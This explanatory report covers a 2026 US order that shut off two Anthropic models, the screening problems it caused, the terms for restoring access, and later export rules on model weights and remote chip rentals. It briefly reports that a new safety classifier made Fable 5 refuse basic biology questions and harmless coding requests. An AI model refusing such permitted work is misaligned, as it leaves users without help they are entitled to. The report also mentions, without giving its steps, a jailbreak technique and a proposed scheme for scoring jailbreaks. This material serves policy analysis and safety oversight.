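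Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion is American but employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. Legion said that losing the models threatened its existence because competitors would gain a lead it could never close. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded the department's powers.

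Legion dropped the case after it regained access. One of its lawyers, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), said the question was whether an agency could cut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No court ruled on that question, so the department can still claim the power it used in June.

Anthropic did not join the lawsuit. It was already in court with the Pentagon, and it had recently filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. A negotiated end within weeks was probably worth more to it than a legal victory many months later.

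On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice process for emerging technologies, whether other models had the same ability, and whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first. They also asked who would decide whether to restore access, and on what criteria. They requested answers by 26 June, the day Lutnick sent the second letter to Anthropic.

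### Why Americans lost access too

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. If it had left the models on, each foreign user might have put it in breach of the order. By turning Americans away, the company lost revenue and goodwill but broke no export law.

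Blocking foreign internet addresses wouldn't have been enough, because millions of foreign nationals live in the United States. It would also have cut off some Americans living abroad. Checking passports wouldn't have been enough either, because the export regulations don't count US permanent residents as foreign persons. A French citizen with a green card would normally be allowed to use the models, but a French student on a visa would not.

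Anthropic would have needed different evidence for different users:

| Who uses the model | Evidence needed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| An individual subscriber | Proof of citizenship or permanent residence, matched to the person | Many Americans have no passport, and a driving licence doesn't prove citizenship |
| An employee of a business customer | The employer's records of which staff qualify | Several people or programs may share one connection |
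| A customer of a product built on Claude | A check by the company that sells the product | Anthropic may never deal with this person |
| A cloud customer | Checks by the cloud provider and then by the buyer | Anthropic depends on two other companies |
| An Anthropic employee | Personnel records | The company may need that person to run or repair the model |

The last group would have been the easiest to sort, because American employers must record whether new staff are citizens, permanent residents or foreigners with permission to work. But if a foreign engineer was the best person to repair a safeguard, excluding her could have made the model less secure.

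Business customers are much harder to screen. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every tool that might call the two models, including tools that switch automatically to the newest model or fall back on another one. Companies also had to check whether foreign contractors and affiliates could reach the models indirectly. Anthropic could have learned very little from a customer's American address. Legion, for example, was in California, but its developers were in Canada.

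Lack of time alone would have prevented a careful check that Friday evening. Suppose 10 million people had uploaded documents and software had settled 95 per cent of the cases. Staff would have had to examine the other 500,000. At five minutes each, 500 trained reviewers working eight hours a day would have needed more than ten working days, about as long as the government took to grant its first exception. The inputs to this calculation are invented, but 10 million is a modest assumption because Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

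The check would also have made mistakes. If 10 per cent of these people were foreign and the check wrongly admitted 0.5 per cent of them, 5,000 foreign users would have got through. If it wrongly rejected 1 per cent of the 9 million who qualified, it would have turned away 90,000. A provider might accept those error rates when enforcing its own rules. Under the order, however, each of the 5,000 wrong admissions could have involved an unlicensed export, and the published parts of the letter contain no allowance for honest mistakes.

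Anthropic might have been able to keep a few customers connected, such as a government agency whose users were all citizens with security clearances. It could at least have asked each of Mythos 5's few customers to confirm who its users were. But it would have needed to design the confirmation, collect the answers and trust them, all after five o'clock on a Friday, so shutting everyone out first was the sensible choice.

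The exception of 26 June was much easier to carry out because Anthropic no longer had to find out each user's nationality. It could compare a customer's account with a list of institutions, which a server can do easily, and the institutions would know who their own employees were. By the wording that Axios quotes, an employee of a listed American bank could use Mythos 5 whatever their nationality. Legion's Canadian developers still couldn't legally use the safer Fable 5.

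This arrangement relied on the government's judgement about institutions and on the institutions' judgement about their staff. It seems to fit the danger better than restrictions based on nationality did, since a trusted employer can supervise a foreign engineer, and American criminals don't need an export licence to use the models. But the list left out anyone the government hadn't thought of or didn't favour, and Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time".

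### The terms for switching the models back on

Anthropic trained a new classifier against the technique in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time, and Commerce's testing centre, CAISI, found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports complaints within days that Fable 5 had become worse at coding tasks and refused basic biology questions. An American security review thus made the model more restrictive for users worldwide, including those in countries that had no part in the review.

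According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick wrote in his final letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

In its own, more detailed announcement, Anthropic said that for models that advance abilities relevant to national security, it would give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign technical staff to help them. It would also tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and provide computing capacity for government research. These measures could help officials judge a future warning on better evidence than they seem to have had in June.

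Anthropic also proposed that developers score jailbreaks on four points: how much ability the attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack the technique helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first point if Anthropic's comparison with other models was right. A shared score would make disagreements between companies and officials more specific, but it wouldn't settle how high a score should be before the government can withdraw a model. Anthropic also drafted the proposal with other companies that would be affected by it.

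An executive order signed on 2 June had also set up a broader, voluntary process in which developers offer advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. Agencies had until August to create a formal method for assessing models' cyber abilities. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said of the limited release of GPT-5.6 that the process wasn't "quite" what his company considered optimal. Anthropic wanted the rules written into law and applied equally to all frontier developers.

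### What allies lost

The order, issued for security reasons, made no exception for allies. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to models it was evaluating, according to The Next Web. Australian security agencies had received Mythos Preview about two weeks before the order, and then had to wait for news about its successor.

Foreign politicians soon used the episode to argue for less dependence on American technology. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited it as a warning before the G7 summit, according to The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5*. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch". Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticised the American approach as volatile.

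The complaint is fairly strong. A foreign hospital or bank can sign a contract with Anthropic, pay its bills and follow every rule, and still lose the service because of a letter it has never seen. An American customer faced the same practical risk in June, but it could sue in its own courts and write to its representatives, while a foreign government had to rely mainly on diplomacy.

The Trump administration was divided over how widely to spread American AI. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who advises the White House, said one group wanted the rest of the world to build on American models so that the US, not China, would set the rules. Another group wanted to hold back the most powerful models. Sudden cutoffs make the first group's goal harder to achieve, because customers abroad can't be sure the service will remain available.

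Most of the documented reactions abroad in those weeks were calls for change, not decisions to buy something else. A cautious buyer could still respond to the shutdown by making sure its software can switch to another model. Switching to another American model protects against a problem at one company, but not against a wider American order. An open-weight model that the buyer runs itself would remain available in both cases, though it would usually be some months behind the frontier.

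Asian developers quickly offered alternatives. NDTV's *Did The US Get Insecure About the AI Arms Race* describes claims that models from the Japanese company Sakana AI and the Chinese companies 360 and Zhipu matched some of Mythos's abilities, and quotes an expert who thought this competition helped to end the ban. The timing is consistent with that view, but also with the simpler explanation that Anthropic had changed its safeguards and made the promises Lutnick wanted. Another analyst pointed out that 360 had reported its own results and that Sakana's product passes requests to other developers' models. If any of those developers are American, Sakana's customers could also lose part of their service in a future shutdown.

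## US export rules on weights and on remote computing

The letter that shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 bound only one company. The Commerce Department had also written a general rule on model weights in January 2025 but never enforced it. In November 2026 the department formally rescinded that rule. On the same day, it put into force a new rule that restricts who may rent computing power on advanced chips and has no provisions specific to weights.

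### A licence for the most advanced weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, gives each type of controlled item an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added ECCN 4E091 for the weights of certain closed models. According to Mondaq (2025), it covered models trained with 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. BIS didn't think any model met the criteria yet but expected the most advanced ones to do so soon.

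A company needed a licence to send such weights to any country, and BIS would normally refuse one for countries outside a favoured group. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Companies headquartered in those countries could receive weights under a standing exception if they met certification and reporting conditions. The control also applied to weights trained abroad on American chips, so a German developer that trained a large enough model on them would have needed American permission to send the weights to India.

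The rule restricted foreign staff less than the June letter did. It required no deemed-export licence for permanent regular employees of companies based in the favoured countries, so most of Anthropic's foreign researchers could presumably have kept working with the weights.

BIS wanted to keep the most capable models from people who might use them for chemical or biological weapons, hacking or mass surveillance, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. A trade group for technology companies complained that the rule was rushed and would discourage the use of American technology. Most of that criticism was about the chip controls in the same rule, which affected far more sales than the control on weights.

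### How other people's releases could lift the control

4E091 never applied to published weights. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the most powerful published one. BIS measured power by the number of operations used to train a model.

Suppose an American company has a closed model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and the largest published model took 10²⁶. The closed weights need a licence. If another developer then publishes a model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ operations, the closed model is no longer controlled from that day, without any decision by BIS. This would be true even if the other developer were a Chinese company that the rule was meant to hold back.

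The exemption is sound in principle, because a licence does little good when anyone can download something better. But the number of operations used to train a model is a poor measure of its capability. A closed model might stay under control even though a published model, trained efficiently with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, matched it in practice. A huge but mediocre published model might also exempt a closed model that was much more dangerous. BIS would also have needed to know how much computation went into each published model, which developers don't always disclose.

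The threshold would have become less effective over time. If better algorithms keep halving the required computation every eight months, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations two years later using an eighth as many, well below the limit.

A further exemption covered closed models built on published ones, provided the extra training took no more than 10²⁵ operations or 10 per cent of the training operations, whichever was higher. A company could therefore adapt a downloaded model quite heavily and still export the result freely.

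These provisions were never tested in practice. After protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The formal rescission took effect on 19 November 2026.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

The new rule addresses a gap in the older chip controls. Since October 2023, American rules had forbidden unlicensed exports of advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China, wherever the chips were going. It was unclear whether this covered a Chinese company renting time on chips in someone else's data centre. As the controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centres there sold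 computing power to Chinese customers, and smugglers probably moved some of the chips to China.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the data centre provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Bureau judges each application case by case.

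The limit is 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP", which is the sum of the total processing performance (TPP) of all the chips. TPP measures a chip's speed, based on its maker's figures. Chips do most of their AI work in multiply-accumulate steps, which multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. A chip's TPP is twice its peak number of these steps per second, in trillions, times the number of bits in each number. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989.5 trillion steps per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. The limit is therefore equivalent to just under 758 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832).

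National Law Review made the same conversion for other hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units that exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB200 rack with 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

This is a small cluster by frontier standards. At 40 per cent of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Finishing in 100 days would take about 29,000. The limit therefore covers much more than the training of new frontier models, because a few hundred chips are also useful for fine-tuning a model or running it for customers.

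A low limit also makes it harder to split a large job into small rentals. BIS adds up the computing power provided by data centres that share a workload as one system, even if they are linked only digitally. A Chinese developer that rented 29,000 H100s in 39 places, each just below the limit, would have to link all 39 to train one model across them, so BIS would count them together.

Law firms differ slightly on how to count separate customers toward the limit. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s in one data centre, they use about 12.7 million TPP together and half that each. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes BIS as counting the access of all covered companies, which would put this data centre over the limit. Katten advises operators to keep a total for each customer group, which would leave it under. A cautious operator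 would presumably use the combined total.

The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them, because BIS thinks chips sent there are more likely to end up with someone other than the buyer. Suppliers that file monthly reports do not need a licence to ship to buyers in these countries whose headquarters or ultimate parent is American.

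### Ninety days, and an exception for recommendations

Data centres that were already selling a "significant volume" of computing power to covered companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't define "significant volume" here, but says it is reasonable to expect the phrase to include anything above the 12 million limit.

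BIS now says the 2023 control already covered any data centre where a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than 50 per cent of the computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's claim that the control "is not, and has never been" limited to direct recipients. On that reading, an operator that rented most of its chips to a Chinese firm in 2024 may have taken part in a violation, and BIS advises violators to report themselves. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns in *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) that it is unclear which existing arrangements get the 90 days.

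Computing power used only for a "commercial recommender system" needs no licence under the new control if the supplier files a report. Such a system ranks or suggests products and content but can't generate anything new. The exclusion would suit a company like ByteDance, which needs many chips to choose videos for TikTok users, but it wouldn't let the company train a chatbot on the same chips. Because the chips can do both jobs, enforcing this limit depends on what the customer promises and what the operator notices.

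Katten also found a contradiction in the rule. Its introduction suggests that operators serving recommender systems need a licence after 90 days, but the binding text exempts them. A company planning to rely on the exclusion would be wise to ask BIS first.

### What a supplier has to find out

BIS's enforcement of the rule depends mainly on what suppliers know. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't avoid the rule by deliberately not asking.

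If a server maker in Taiwan wants to sell 1,000 H100s to a data centre in Norway, it must obtain the data centre's know-your-customer records and be able to show them to BIS. If one of the data centre's customers is a Swiss start-up that will use 800 of the chips, the data centre's checks must cover who directly or indirectly owns or controls the start-up. If its ultimate parent is in Shenzhen, the sale needs a licence, because 800 H100s come to about 12.7 million TPP.

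If the data centre refuses to hand over its records or doesn't have them, BIS treats this as a red flag. The supplier then counts as knowing about a prohibited use unless it clears up the doubt before the sale.

The start-up might instead be wholly Swiss but train models for a company in Shenzhen. That counts too, so the supplier may have to find out whom its customer's customers work for. This is harder when a broker or reseller is involved.

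Control can also change after delivery. If a Chinese group buys the Swiss start-up a year later, BIS treats the new use of the chips as a transfer within Norway, so the data centre needs a licence even though the chips have not moved. The server maker is required to warn the data centre about this when it sells the chips without a licence. But the chips will keep working for the start-up until someone at the data centre learns of the purchase and acts on it.

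The ownership checks resemble those behind Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled customers, but breaking the BIS rule violates US law rather than a company's terms, and suppliers have to do much of the checking for the government. They have to ask about any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control, but the licence requirement depends on where a customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Suppliers would have to record a Chinese investor's 30 per cent stake in the start-up, for example, though that stake alone might not make a licence necessary.

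Banks may also become enforcers. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) advises lenders to check which customers a data centre depends on and to write suitable conditions into the loan. An operator that could lose its financing has a reason to keep good records even if BIS never inspects them.

### Chips that could prove where they are

Nothing in the chip enforces these rules. An H100 in Norway does the same calculations for a shipping company as for a firm in Shenzhen. The data centre's software can refuse an account, but people must first decide whose account it is.

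In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton proposed the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require exporters to fit advanced chips with a way of verifying their location. In one common design, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shenzhen. A slow network can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. The method fails if somebody extracts the key and uses it in another device.

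The November rule relies on licences and records rather than on such a mechanism. Location checks would help against smuggling, which the licences for the five countries are meant to prevent. If BIS could confirm every month that a chip was still in Malaysia, it might not need to be so suspicious of Malaysian buyers. The checks would not address remote access, because a chip rented remotely is still where its owner said it would be.

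The rule also leaves out chips in the United States, since these have never been exported. A Chinese company that can't rent 1,000 H100s in Norway can still rent them in Virginia without breaking this rule, although American authorities can inspect a data centre there more easily.

### Does Commerce have power over a service?

WilmerHale doubts that the department has the legal authority for all of the rule. The Export Control Reform Act covers exports of goods, software and technology, and someone who rents computing time receives none of these. For this reason, BIS used to advise companies that providing computing capacity "would not be subject to" its regulations. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have let it restrict foreign adversaries' remote access to technologies such as AI chips. That support suggests that BIS did not already have this power,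 and Congress has not passed the bill.

BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". This argument is somewhat persuasive because the rule is mostly about hardware. Export law often makes a licence depend on what the buyer will do with a product, and a condition on who will use a chip can be seen as a similar condition. An agency may also support a bill to remove doubt about a power it thinks it already has.

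This defence works best for new sales, where a chip crosses a border. It is much weaker for chips that have been in a Norwegian data centre for two years, because the only new event is that the operator has taken on a customer. BIS has to call this a "transfer" to bring it under the law. The weakest claim is that most of this was already illegal in 2023. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "contestable", and a company that relied on the earlier advice would have a good argument that BIS had told it the opposite.

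Courts may take a long time to settle the question, if they ever do. The Act blocks most of the usual grounds for suing the agency, as it would have for Anthropic's customers in June. Most companies that depend on American chips would probably rather apply for a licence than sue the office that grants it. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, but companies must comply in the meantime.

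### What binds weights now

With 4E091 gone, no published US export control applies specifically to the weights of advanced models. Someone who steals weights can still be prosecuted for trade secret theft, and general export restrictions still apply to dealings with embargoed countries or military intelligence services. The department could also send another company a letter like the one Anthropic received in June. But closed weights stay closed mostly because developers choose to keep them secret and protect them.

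The new rule may limit API access more than exports of weights. It covers a data centre customer that provides models to a company from one of the listed countries. If OpenAI or Google serves the Singapore subsidiaries of Chinese companies from servers rented in a Singapore data centre, a supplier of new chips to that data centre might need a licence. It is unclear how to count the TPP, since the same chip may serve a Chinese company one second and an Indonesian hospital the next. The providers could avoid the problem by serving these subsidiaries from the United States.

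US export rules treat chips and weights differently. If an American developer agreed to sell a Malaysian bank its best closed model, along with the servers to run it, the servers would need a licence because they were going to Malaysia. The weights would need a licence only if the Commerce Department had already written to the developer to require one.
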